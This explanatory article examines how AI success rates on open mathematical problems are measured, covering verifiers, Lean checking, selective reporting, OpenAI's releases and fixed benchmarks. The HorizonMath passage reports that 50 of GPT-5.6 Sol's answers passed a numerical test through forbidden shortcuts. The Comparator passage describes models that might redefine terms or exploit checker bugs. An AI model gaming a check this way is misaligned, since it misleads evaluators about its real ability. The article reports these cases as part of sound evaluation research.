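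Li and colleagues also tested whether the harness or web access changed the results. To compare harnesses, they gave Qwen3.8-Max the same 82 problems in OpenCode and Claude Code, without web access, and GLM-5.3 judged the answers. The model solved 7 problems in OpenCode and 5 in Claude Code. Three problems were solved only in OpenCode and one only in Claude Code. If each of those four problems had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen 5 times in 8, so the difference could easily be luck.

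Claude Code solved 5 problems both with and without web access, but not the same 5. With web access, it solved three new problems and failed on three it had solved before. The number of answers with substantial partial progress rose from 59 to 68. Each setup ran only once per problem, so it is unclear how much of the change came from web access and how much from ordinary variation between runs.

Measuring a judge's error rate requires comparing its verdicts with those of experts, and few such comparisons are large enough. Of the 16 proofs in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, 13 are flawed and 3 are correct, so a judge that rejected every proof would be right 81% of the time. Even if a judge caught all 13 flawed proofs, the 95% confidence interval for its false acceptance rate would run from 0% to 25%. To show that the rate is below 1%, as the example of 5 solutions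 in 100 problems requires, a judge would have to reject about 370 flawed proofs without accepting any.

Software faults can make checks unreliable. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a system in which three models reviewed each proof. In one round, two models found real flaws, while the third returned only an error message from its provider's server. The software recorded all three responses as rejections. The proof was wrong in this case, but the same fault could cause the system to reject a correct proof, with no sign that one model had never read it.

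### Programs that check an answer

Some problems have answers that are very hard to find but that a short program can check. Benchmark designers call this a generator–verifier gap. The solver submits a definite object, such as a number, formula or polynomial, and the program returns pass or fail.

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in HorizonMath, a set of 113 problems, most of them unsolved. Two of its three kinds of check use a program to test an object that the model constructs. Some problems ask for an object that beats a published record, and the program measures the improvement. Others ask for an object that nobody has found, such as three 10 × 10 Latin squares that fit together in a particular way, and the program tests every required property. If the program has no bugs, a pass in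 either case shows that the object meets the stated conditions.

The remaining problems ask for an exact formula for a number that people can calculate only approximately. One concerned an integral from a physics paper, with a value of about 1.77425. GPT-5.4 Pro proposed a formula built from the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions:

Γ(1/4)² ÷ (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² ÷ √π

The formula agrees with the integral to 140 digits. HorizonMath requires only 20, or fewer if the reference value is less precise. Such a match is strong evidence but not a proof, because two different numbers can share many digits. For example, e raised to the power π√163 isn't a whole number, but it differs from one by less than a trillionth and agrees with it to more than 20 significant digits. Wang and colleagues give a proof of the model's formula in their paper.

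Cheating is a bigger danger than coincidence. A model can calculate the integral numerically and return the digits, or adjust a meaningless formula until it fits. HorizonMath forbids both, shows the model at most five significant figures and uses a language model to check for forbidden methods. This checker rejected 50 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness that had passed the numerical test. GPT-5.6 Sol had one attempt at each of the 113 problems, so accepting those answers would have raised its success rate by 44 percentage points. HorizonMath's scores therefore depend heavily on the checker, which Wang and colleagues say may occasionally accept a loophole or reject a valid solution.

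Epoch AI's benchmark of open problems checks solutions to each problem with a separate program, called a verifier. One problem in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announcement was to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular, very rare set of symmetries. A computer can quickly test any proposed polynomial. For problems that need a construction for every whole number, the solver must submit an algorithm, and the verifier runs it on a few numbers for which nobody knows a construction. Success on those numbers is strong evidence of a general solution, but the algorithm could still fail on others.

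Writing a good verifier has proved difficult. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems from its benchmark because their verifiers couldn't reliably recognise correct solutions. One was to find an algorithm that decides whether a knot can be undone by passing one strand through another a single time. Epoch AI had classed this problem as a potential breakthrough, and a model might have solved it without receiving credit. Epoch AI also warns that a verifier may accept an answer that lacks the mathematical advance it was meant to detect.

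Some tasks may be impossible. If three Latin squares of the required kind don't exist, no answer can pass, and proving this gets no credit. Epoch AI aimed for problems that its contributors thought were at least 80% likely to have a solution, though many contributors were unsure. In September it removed another problem because the counterexample it asked for might be too large for the verifier to check.

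Adamczewski and Bloom report that Epoch AI expects 10% to 40% of its problems to be unsolvable as stated. In a set of 50 problems, that would be 5 to 20. A model that solved 6 of the 50 would have a success rate of 12%, but it would have solved 13% to 20% of the solvable problems. Nobody knows which problems are unsolvable, so the exact share can't be calculated.

The largest limitation is the choice of problems. Most open problems in mathematics require a proof of a general statement, which no short program can check. Epoch AI also leaves out searches for counterexamples to conjectures that mathematicians believe, such as Goldbach's. A counterexample would be easy to check, but if the conjecture is true, none exists, and a model's failure to find one would not be evidence about its ability. The remaining problems mostly require concrete constructions, many of them in combinatorics and number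 theory. Models may be unusually good or bad at these, so their success rate may not carry over to the rest of mathematics.

Verifying an answer also doesn't show who found it. In August a team of people working with AI found the degree-23 polynomial, and one of them said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. Epoch AI first credited only the people and later introduced a "human + AI" label for cases where AI was essential but didn't work alone.

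### Formal proofs

Epoch AI considered using Lean for that benchmark but decided against it because Lean's library lacked the basic definitions of many fields, some solutions might need concepts that nobody had formalised, and models might exploit bugs in the software. Adamczewski and Bloom accepted the first two limitations when they built their benchmark of Erdős problems, and addressed the third by using Comparator, a program that Lean's developers maintain.

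Comparator takes two files, a trusted statement of the problem and the model's submission, and compiles each in isolation so that code hidden in the submission can't interfere with the result. First, it checks that the theorem in the submission is identical to the trusted one, including every definition it depends on, so a model can't redefine "prime" to make a hard claim about primes trivial. Second, it checks that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which excludes "sorry", a placeholder that lets an unfinished proof compile. Finally, Lean's kernel checks the whole proof again, in case the submission avoided some checks the first time.

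If all three checks succeed, the theorem follows from the axioms, unless there is a bug in the kernel, in Comparator or in the software that isolates the submission. No mathematician has to read the proof to confirm this. In the formula, b is close to zero, so few of the recorded successes will be wrong proofs, even for a model that solves one problem in a thousand and makes many false claims.

As with any Lean proof, a person still has to judge whether the formal statement captures the original problem, and translation errors can be easy to miss. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 when subtracting them. The statement that a − b = 0 only when a = b is therefore false for natural numbers in Lean, because a = 2 and b = 3 also give 0. A model could submit a valid disproof of this Lean version even though the statement is true under ordinary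 subtraction.

Adamczewski and Bloom took the statements for 50 of their 68 conjectures from Google DeepMind's public collection, and Bloom chose the version that best represented each problem. Software translated the other 18, and Bloom checked each translation. Few benchmarks have a reviewer who knows the problems as well as he does.

This review is easiest when other people wrote the statement long before the proof. For example, many people had seen the Lean library's statement of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge released a proof. The review is harder when one team supplies both the statement and the proof. When OpenAI released ten results in August 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that a mathematician still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the open problem.

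OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, was much larger, with 722 manuscripts about 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them for errors within 24 hours. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer found in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. The other 58% needed a full check by some other method. Four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in Lean matched the original problems, and OpenAI had repaired 14 other proofs.

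Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem's assumptions are true, so it can accept a proof of "if H, then C" even when H is false. If the assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows. Lean will accept, for example, a proof that every whole number that is both even and odd is larger than a million. Some of the Lean proofs in Khaitan and colleagues' study assume geometric facts, which a specialist has to confirm even though Lean has confirmed the reasoning. Fixing the theorem's statement in advance prevents a model from adding assumptions, but the person who wrote the statement may still have included a false one.

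The format can also make one solution count as several successes. One of the Erdős problems asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7. Comparator needs a statement to prove or disprove, so Adamczewski and Bloom wrote three, one for each possible answer. A proof that the answer is 5 would also disprove the other two statements, so it could raise a model's score by 3 out of 68, or 4.4 percentage points.

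Checking with Lean is more likely than human refereeing to miss a correct solution. When a sound argument is hard to formalise, the reason is often that it relies on a standard theorem missing from Lean's library. A specialist would simply cite the theorem, but the model has to prove it first, which can take more work than the new argument itself. Adamczewski and Bloom think their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability for this reason.

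They also give no credit for showing that an Erdős conjecture would imply a famous unsolved one, such as the Collatz conjecture, although mathematicians would often regard that as the most that can be done on the problem for now. A human referee could recognise the value of such a result, and could also pass a correct argument that cites a textbook theorem, as First Proof's referees did. Thirty specialists took two days to reach those referees' 39 verdicts, and a new system would need new verdicts, whereas Comparator can check another model's proofs without more work from mathematicians.

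## Which attempts get reported

An expert or a proof checker can confirm that a model's solution is right, but this doesn't show how many other problems the same model failed to solve. People usually announce a proof they get from a model and move on to another problem when they get nothing. This selective reporting can make a model that rarely succeeds look like one that usually does.

### How a 2% rate can look like 65%

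Here p is the true success rate, s is the chance that someone reports a success, and f is the chance that someone reports a failure. Then:

share of successes among reports = s × p ÷ [s × p + f × (1 − p)]

Suppose people make 10,000 attempts with a model that succeeds 2% of the time. They get 200 successes and 9,800 failures. If they report 90% of the successes and 1% of the failures, the public sees 180 successes and 98 failures, so about 65% of the reports are successes.

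The same reporting habits also hide differences between models:

| True success rate | Share of successes among reports |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 31% |
| 2% | 65% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 40% | 98% |

When people report almost none of their failed attempts, a model that succeeds 40% of the time looks barely better than one that succeeds 10% of the time. If they report no failures, any model that succeeds even once appears to have a 100% success rate.

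Estimating the true success rate from reported attempts requires knowing how many times more likely a success is to be reported than a failure, which is usually unknown. If 65% of reported attempts are successes, and people report 90% of successes and 1% of failures, the true rate is 2%. If they still report 90% of successes but 10% of failures, the true rate is 17%. If they report failures as often as successes, it is 65%.

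The formula also assumes that every reported success is real. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that he sees more and more papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read, in which an AI wrote the proof, checked it and wrote it up. If any of these proofs are wrong, they are failures reported as successes.

Even the number of real solutions is weak evidence of a model's ability unless we know how many attempts were made. Bloom was surprised that, until May 2026, most new results on Erdős problems came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models rather than from companies with stronger internal models. One possible explanation is that hobbyists made many more attempts. If, for example, hobbyists made 10,000 attempts with a 1% success rate and a company made 700 with a 2% rate, the hobbyists would have about 100 successes (some of them repeats) and the company about 14, even though the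 company's success rate was twice as high. Barreto and Price tried problems in batches, and nobody has counted how many other people did the same.

### Tao's estimate from January 2026

Terence Tao keeps a wiki page that tracks AI contributions to the Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, he warns on the page against inferring success rates from the list of solutions, because people rarely report failures.

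Tao also noticed that solutions tended to be simpler when AI had done more of the work. He attributed this partly to selection. An autonomous system is easy to run on hundreds of obscure problems, so it finds the few that have straightforward solutions. On harder problems, people planned the strategy and gave the model particular calculations or parts of the proof. A solution that AI found alone is therefore evidence of the model's ability, but also a sign that the problem may have been easy.

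Tao estimated at the time that 1% to 2% of the open Erdős problems were simple enough for AI tools to solve with minimal human help. About 700 problems were marked open, so that meant roughly 7 to 14 problems. His estimate was of the share of problems the tools could solve, which differs from a success rate per attempt because a model may need several attempts to solve one.

The estimate of 1% to 2% applied to tools such as GPT-5.2 Pro. By the autumn, GPT-6 Astra had solved 2 of the 68 hard problems that Bloom picked, so the estimate is probably now far too low for the list as a whole.

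In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) writes that most data on what AI can do in mathematics do not come from controlled conditions and are subject to "severe reporting bias". He states the general claim about AI as a template: some tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research tasks with some success rate. An announcement could give specifics for each "some", but Tao writes that in practice the number of attempts, the human help, the computing power and the overlap with earlier literature often remain undisclosed.

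### A public log of attempts

One remedy is to publish the failures too. *Problem Hunting with LLMs* is a public log of attempts by leading models, mostly GPT-5.2 Pro, at Erdős problems and at questions from MathOverflow, a forum for professional mathematicians. The mathematician Paata Ivanisvili had the idea for the log, and he and Mehmet Mars Seven began it in the winter of 2025–26.

In this log, "solved" marks only a claimed solution. A separate label records the community's assessment of the answer. An answer starts as "unreviewed", and reviewers can mark it as "incorrect", "partial" or "plausible", among other labels. They use "technicality" for an answer that fits the problem's wording but misses its intent, "known" for one that reproduces an existing result, and "trivial" for one that follows immediately from standard results. Only "accepted" means that someone has verified the answer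 as correct, with a citation.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* puts the log's success rate on Erdős problems at 1% to 2%, with the successes concentrated among the easier ones. The article mainly reports that a user named Neel Somani obtained a proof of Problem 281 from GPT-5.2 Pro, which Tao called perhaps the most unambiguous case yet of AI solving an open problem. A reader who saw only the news of the proof would have no reason to suspect a success rate as low as 2%.

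The Decoder gives the success rate without the counts, so the rate's precision is unclear. Two successes in 100 attempts would give a 95% confidence interval from 0.2% to 7%, while 20 in 1,000 would give 1.2% to 3.1%. The log can also suffer from selective reporting, because contributors decide which attempts to submit. Entering every problem before running the model would prevent this, because failed attempts would be logged along with successful ones. The share of successes in the log would then equal the success rate across all attempts.

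### A survey of 32,944 papers

A much larger collection of results appears to show a very high success rate. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) covers all 32,944 papers posted to arXiv's mathematics categories between 1 March and 20 August 2026. In 3,575 of them, the authors disclosed using AI. In 1,712 of those, the use was substantive, meaning that AI helped with the mathematics, for instance by constructing a proof, formulating a problem or formalising an argument.

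These 1,712 papers contained 717 records of named open problems:

| Status, going by the authors' description | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved by proof | 329 | 46% |
| Resolved by disproof | 181 | 25% |
| Partly resolved | 93 | 13% |
| Still open | 103 | 14% |
| Unclear | 11 | 2% |

Altogether, the authors described 510 of the 717 problems (71%) as resolved. This isn't a success rate, mainly because people who try a model on a problem and get nowhere seldom write a paper about it. Suppose that all 207 other records were failed attempts. The formula then gives very different success rates, depending on how much likelier authors are to write up a success than a failure:

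| How much likelier a success is to become a paper | Implied success rate |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 71% |
| 10 times | 20% |
| 90 times | 2.7% |
| 1,000 times | 0.2% |

Even that calculation assumes that all 207 are failures, and some may not be. A paper can solve one problem with AI and mention another as future work.

The 510 resolutions are also unverified. A small language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, read each paper and labeled the problems based on what its authors wrote, quoting the paper to support its answers about AI use. It didn't check the mathematics. Jin and colleagues are still comparing the model's labels with human ones, and they describe the result as evidence about the kinds of claims people make, not as a count of solved problems.

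Some of the problems the survey lists as "resolved" weren't open. The 50 oldest begin with the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which identifies the powers of 2 that are 7 more than a perfect square. Ramanujan posed it in 1913 and Trygve Nagell proved it in 1948. Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a textbook result from the 1950s, is also among them. In both cases the authors named Aristotle among their tools, so they were probably formalising a known proof. The 50 also include two versions of the sum-product conjecture, each from a separate paper, and three records from a single paper, so records don't correspond one-to-one with problems or attempts.

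The survey is more useful for measuring how quickly mathematicians are adopting AI. The share of papers with substantive AI use rose from 1.4% in March to 14% in August. The true figures are probably higher because some authors don't disclose their use. A tenfold rise in use would sharply increase the number of reported solutions even if the success rate stayed the same.

### OpenAI's ten results

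On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of Astra, then its next major model. One was the first proof that non-sofic groups exist, which settled a central question in group theory. Another was the largest possible volume, in every dimension, of a convex body whose only interior grid point is its centre of mass. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes the announced results as "a selection of ten results", each of which resolved or made substantial progress on a long-standing open problem.

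OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had tried or what it had selected the ten from. It could have left out successes as well as failures, if the model had also solved problems that seemed less interesting.

OpenAI said that finding the ten solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens in total at the prices of its Sol model, or roughly $200 each. The programmer Simon Willison, in a 2026 blog post also titled *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, understood this as up to $2,000 per problem. He also pointed out a more important omission, that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent money on without solving them.

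In September, the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a mathematics blog where someone had repeated a rumour from San Francisco that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems. That would make the success rate 2%. If each failure also cost $200, OpenAI would have spent $100,000, or $10,000 per result. But the rumour is hearsay that passed through several people, so the 2% is not reliable enough to use as a measured rate.

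OpenAI said that its system generated the mathematical arguments, that people then wrote the manuscripts with the same model, and that the model formalised the arguments in Lean. It published the model's retrospective accounts of how it found each proof, but not the original reasoning. Willison also wanted to see the prompts. Without them, an outsider can't tell whether a prompt contained only the question or also a hint about the method.

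OpenAI had been more open in February, when it published its attempts at all ten First Proof problems. People outside OpenAI had chosen those problems and announced them in advance, so a missing answer would have been obvious.

### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

OpenAI did disclose how many problems its model had attempted for the 6 October release. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that, according to the company, an unreleased model had attempted about 4,000 research problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) gives the same number.

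He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, describes the release as 722 papers on 372 open problems. The Express Tribune describes the 372 more cautiously, as sets of related results that can include a main finding, supporting arguments and alternative proofs. The success rate depends on what counts as a success:

| What counts as a success | Number | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Every manuscript | 722 | 18% |
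| Every set of results | 372 | 9.3% |
| Problems that OpenAI says are fully solved | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Sets with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

The 18% is wrong as a success rate because it counts manuscripts about the same problem separately. The last two figures use percentages from Leech and colleagues, who report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and solutions of special cases for another 27%. A strict rate, which counts only complete solutions to the stated problem, is therefore about 6% if the claims hold up. The Lean figure is a rate of checked results, which may include partial ones.

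Leech and colleagues also note that 9% is far below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. Neither figure means much without the list of problems it is based on. Leech and colleagues call the 4,000 "major open problems", but OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how the company chose them.

The reported cost also leaves out the problems on which the model found nothing. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that this is worth between $100 and $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, including them brings the average cost to between about $1,100 and $11,000 for each of the 372 results.

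Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that OpenAI said most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Slashdot, in *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), reports "almost all" rather than most. OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so outsiders have to take its word about how much human help the rest involved.

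In the best-known result, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. This is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and it puts a much tighter limit on how far the count of primes can differ from its predicted value. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI says this result didn't come from its standard procedure, and they infer that it needed far more than three hours of computing. The result therefore doesn't show what one prompt can do, and it may not belong in the 9% at all.

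The two releases disclosed different things:

| | August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 10 | 372 sets in 722 manuscripts |
| Problems attempted | Not disclosed | About 4,000 |
| Computing cost of the successes | About $2,000 in total | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro each |
| Human help | People wrote the manuscripts with the model | One prompt to one agent for most results |
| Prompts | Not published | Published for ten results |

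### What mathematicians made of the release

Most of the first reactions to the October release were about its best results. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said a person who had done this would receive "an instant Fields Medal", according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026). The article describes mathematicians as divided between excitement and alarm, with some fearing for peer review and the value of graduate study.

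Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected short signed comments within days. Tim Santens had thought of the result on the zeta function as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two unrelated problems. The technique replaces a geometric space with an object from the theory of dynamical systems. Sauer's comment is particularly informative because he knows the technique well enough to judge how unexpected its use was. But the website asked for gut feelings, and people wrote about the results that had struck them, not about the roughly 3,600 problems for which there was nothing to read.

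Later judgements were more mixed. He writes that mathematicians generally agree that the results range from work worthy of a Fields Medal to claims that are wrong. He thinks many were upset because OpenAI hadn't formalised every proof or checked every paper. OpenAI had warned that some of the unformalised results "could have issues", in a statement quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the results in theoretical computer science and related fields.

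An error in one paper could also affect others. The release includes a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues report that this proof relies on two other new, unconfirmed results from the same release. If either were wrong, OpenAI would lose at least two successes, unless someone found another proof.

OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton about how to present the work. The group stressed that its advice was not an endorsement, and called the release "the beginning, not the completion" of the process of understanding the results.

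### What a list of successes can prove

Adamczewski and Bloom's phrase "a numerator without a denominator" fits the August release. Such a list still gives a minimum count of solved problems and proves that models can solve some open problems. Epoch AI similarly says that results such as the disproof of the unit distance conjecture "function as an existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics.

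Both conclusions hold only if someone has checked the results. For the October release, the most cautious minimum is the roughly 156 sets with complete Lean proofs, provided the formal statements match the original questions. That minimum would rise as experts confirmed more of the other sets.

A list of successes sometimes shows the minimum share of open problems a model can solve. The August results settled three Erdős problems when Bloom's website listed about 650 as open. The model could therefore solve at least about 0.5% of those problems, however many others OpenAI tried without success. The true share could be much higher.

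Reporting only successes is enough for some purposes, because a correct proof remains correct however many failed attempts came before it. Hiding the failures does exaggerate how often the model succeeds. Selective reporting is more dangerous in drug trials, where patients can recover by chance. If a company runs 20 trials of a useless drug, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to show a benefit, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Publishing only that trial would make the drug look effective.

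A mathematician who needs the theorem can use it without knowing the success rate. One verified solution is also enough to refute the claim that language models can never solve a serious open problem. In security, a single success may matter more than the success rate. Willison mentions that Anthropic spent $100,000 using Claude to look for weaknesses in cryptography. If such a search breaks a code, its users have to replace it, however many attempts the search took.

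A low success rate may not matter much, even to someone paying for the attempts, if the total cost is known and a computer can check the answers. Ten important theorems for $100,000 could be cheap compared with the salaries of specialists who might work on them for years.

But someone deciding whether to try a model on their own problem needs the success rate. The same list of ten successes could come from 50 attempts or from 5,000. Even if the person's problem were typical of those the company had tried, the expected cost of a solution at $200 per attempt would be $1,000 in the first case and $100,000 in the second.

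The total number of attempts, such as OpenAI's 4,000, is only part of what a mathematician would need to know. They would also need to see which problems the model failed on, to judge whether those were harder than the ones it solved. Tao wants the profession to create new places to publish negative and partial results, and some researchers have built benchmarks that fix the list of problems before any model tries them.

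## Rates measured on fixed problem sets

A benchmark avoids selective reporting by fixing the problems, the budget and the harness before any model starts, and by counting every failure. Epoch AI published two such benchmarks in August and September 2026. OEIS Open has 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, and FrontierMath Erdős has the 68 hard problems that Bloom picked.

AI systems have gone further since then. By 29 October, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 Erdős problems as solved, many of them in OpenAI's October release. Those solutions came from an unknown number of attempts on unknown budgets, so the success rates below come from the controlled runs:

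| Problem set | Model | Budget per attempt | Solved | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OEIS Open, random subset | Claude Fable 5 | $200 | 44 of 100 | 44% | 34% to 54% |
| OEIS Open, random subset | GPT-5.6 Sol | $200 | 43 of 100 | 43% | 33% to 53% |
| OEIS Open, full set | Claude Opus 4.8 | $50 | 147 of 492 | 30% | 26% to 34% |
| FrontierMath Erdős | GPT-6 Astra (pre-release) | $300 | 2 of 68 | 2.9% | 0.4% to 10% |
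| FrontierMath Erdős | Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 | $300 | 0 of 68 each | 0% | 0% to 5% |

Claude Fable 5 has the highest score on one benchmark and a zero on the other. Khaitan and colleagues also used a fixed list of problems and counted every failure, but they did not set a fixed budget. Their success rate of 9 in 87 (10%) falls between those two scores.

### Conjectures from an encyclopedia of sequences

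Each entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public reference work, describes a list of whole numbers, such as the primes. Contributors often add conjectures about patterns they have noticed. George Tsoukalas and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected 2,649 of these conjectures that were still open. They told Gemini to pick 500 that were interesting, non-trivial and suited to automated proof, but not famous. A Gemini-based agent then wrote these in Lean. Eight were excluded for technical reasons, leaving 492, or 19% of the original collection.

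Most of these conjectures have probably received little attention. For 47% of them, the sequence's entry lists no links or references, and a paper that cites a sequence may not discuss the conjecture about it. Adamczewski also found that one prolific contributor, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the set.

One of the harder solved examples is Aspen Meissner's 2025 conjecture that when the squares from 1 to n² are each divided by n, the remainders add up to at most (n² − 1)/2. For n = 7, the remainders are 1, 4, 2, 2, 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 14, below the limit of 24.

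Claude Fable 5 proved this for $86. Its proof compares the remainders of the squares with those of the negative squares, which for n = 7 are 6, 3, 5, 5, 3, 6 and 0. Together, the two lists add up to at most n(n − 1). Most of the proof shows that the squares' remainders never have the larger total, so they add up to at most n(n − 1)/2, which is within Meissner's limit.

Each model had one attempt per conjecture and could either prove or disprove it. At $50 per attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 30% of the full set, GPT-5.5 solved 26%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 22%. To save money, Adamczewski ran Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol only on a random subset of 100 conjectures.

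### Cheap solutions and misstated conjectures

Adamczewski used the Lean statements without rechecking them, and some don't match what the contributors meant. One solved conjecture is that a sequence matches another in a paper's figure, apart from a shift in numbering. The Lean version is trivially true because it defines the second sequence as a copy of the first, and a model proved the Lean version for $3.

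Adamczewski (2026) announced the results of *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* on a mailing list for the encyclopedia's contributors, who soon found more misstated conjectures. D. S. McNeil pointed out that a model had used zero to refute a conjecture about positive whole numbers. Antti Karttunen found that one claimed disproof was false because the Lean statement contained a mix-up between two sequences. Adamczewski agreed that such cases were misstated, and advised people to be sceptical of any conjecture that a model had resolved for less than $5.

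That advice applies to many of the results. Claude Opus 4.8 on the full set and Claude Fable 5 on the subset together solved 153 conjectures, and the published costs imply that at least 68 of these (44%) cost less than $5 each to solve. If all 68 were misstated, which is very unlikely, the other 85 would still be 17% of the 492.

The $5 threshold is only a rough guide. A model proved a simple but genuine conjecture about perfect numbers (numbers equal to the sum of their smaller divisors) for $3. But the paper lists a cost of $6 for the false disproof that Karttunen found, although another run had produced one for under $1.

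Tsoukalas and colleagues report that a person reviewed all 44 conjectures their system had solved and found none misstated. This is reassuring because misstated conjectures are often easy to settle and should be among the first solved. Adamczewski thinks most of the statements are probably fine.

### AlphaProof Nexus and the effect of the harness

The 44 solutions came from AlphaProof Nexus, which Google DeepMind built for this kind of work. DeepMind had already tried it on the same 492 conjectures, so its success rate was 9%.

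AlphaProof Nexus keeps a shared pool of proof sketches, which are Lean files with gaps where steps are missing. Copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro each choose a sketch and try to improve it. They can also pass a single gap to AlphaProof, a specialised system that searches for the missing steps. Copies of a cheaper model rank the sketches so the better ones get chosen more often. The search ends when a sketch has no gaps left.

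Adamczewski's basic harness has only a command line, a text editor and a tool that shows the remaining time and budget. Claude Opus 4.8 solved more than three times as many conjectures with it, at a similar cost per successful attempt. Adamczewski takes this as a sign that it may be better to give a model simple tools and let it decide how to use them. But newer models may also explain much of the gap, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February 2026, two to three months before GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

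Adamczewski ran a fairer test by trying each of three models in several harnesses on the subset of 100, at $200 per attempt. One version added an offline library of mathematics papers to the basic harness. Another, DeepAgent, let the model delegate work to subagents, keep notes between steps and follow a to-do list. Neither made much difference. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored between 36% and 41% in every version, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 28% or 29%.

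With 100 conjectures, each score has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the test could have missed a small benefit. The papers also stop in 2022, and little may have been written about sequences that hardly anyone has cited. Yao and colleagues also saw no improvement when they gave agents a frozen library, though they used different problems.

An elaborate harness may help more on other problems. In the third round of First Proof, GPT-6 Astra alone solved 7 of 10 problems, and ProofCouncil, which is built on Astra, solved 9, though a difference of two problems could be luck. First Proof reports costs of $36 for Astra and $1,888 for ProofCouncil, so Astra's seven solutions cost about $5 each and ProofCouncil's two additional solutions cost about $930 each.

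### Sixty-eight hard Erdős problems

FrontierMath Erdős uses DeepAgent and the offline papers by default, in case future models make better use of them. GPT-6 Astra solved Problem 74 in 15 hours and Problem 126 in 16 hours.

Problem 126 is about how many primes divide at least one of the sums made by adding pairs of numbers from a set of n different whole numbers. For the set 1, 2, 3, the sums are 3, 4 and 5, and the primes are 2, 3 and 5. In their first joint paper, Erdős and Paul Turán proved that the number of primes grows at least as fast as the logarithm of n. Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster, and Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as the square root of n.

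Adamczewski and Bloom meant to limit Astra to $300 per attempt, but the harness let it spend almost twice that. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the harness used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. The attempts that reached the limit had actually spent $545 to $572. These failures still count, because an attempt that fails with $550 would also have failed with $300. Only the disproof of Problem 1, which cost $405, had to be removed from the score.

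The mistake could still have affected the result. When Astra had spent $300, its budget tool showed only about $160 spent and $140 left. If the tool had shown that the money was running out, Astra might have stopped exploring and finished a proof sooner.

### Why the rates differ so much

Most of the gap comes from the choice of problems, because the two benchmarks test models in nearly the same way. Tsoukalas and colleagues told Gemini to avoid famous problems, while Bloom looked for the hardest and most interesting ones left on his list.

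AlphaProof Nexus shows the same effect on an easier set of Erdős problems. It solved 9% of the OEIS conjectures but only 9 of 353 Erdős statements (2.5%). The 353 were the statements volunteers had already written in Lean, including separate parts and variants of the same problem, and nobody had selected them for difficulty.

Many OEIS conjectures are also patterns that someone noticed in a table of numbers, which a computer can sometimes refute by finding a large enough counterexample. Sun conjectured in 2013 that a certain search always ends before a limit that depends on n. Claude Fable 5 found that the conjecture fails at n = 550,172, where the limit is at most 17,135,926 and the search takes at least 17,135,927 steps. Close to half of the solutions on the subset of 100 were disproofs, while counterexamples made up only 21% of the results in OpenAI's October release, according to Leech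 and colleagues.

Lean is a bigger obstacle for the Erdős problems than for conjectures about sequences, which mostly need whole numbers and basic operations that Lean's library covers well. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that OpenAI's written proof for the unit distance problem took 18 pages, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that the library lacked.

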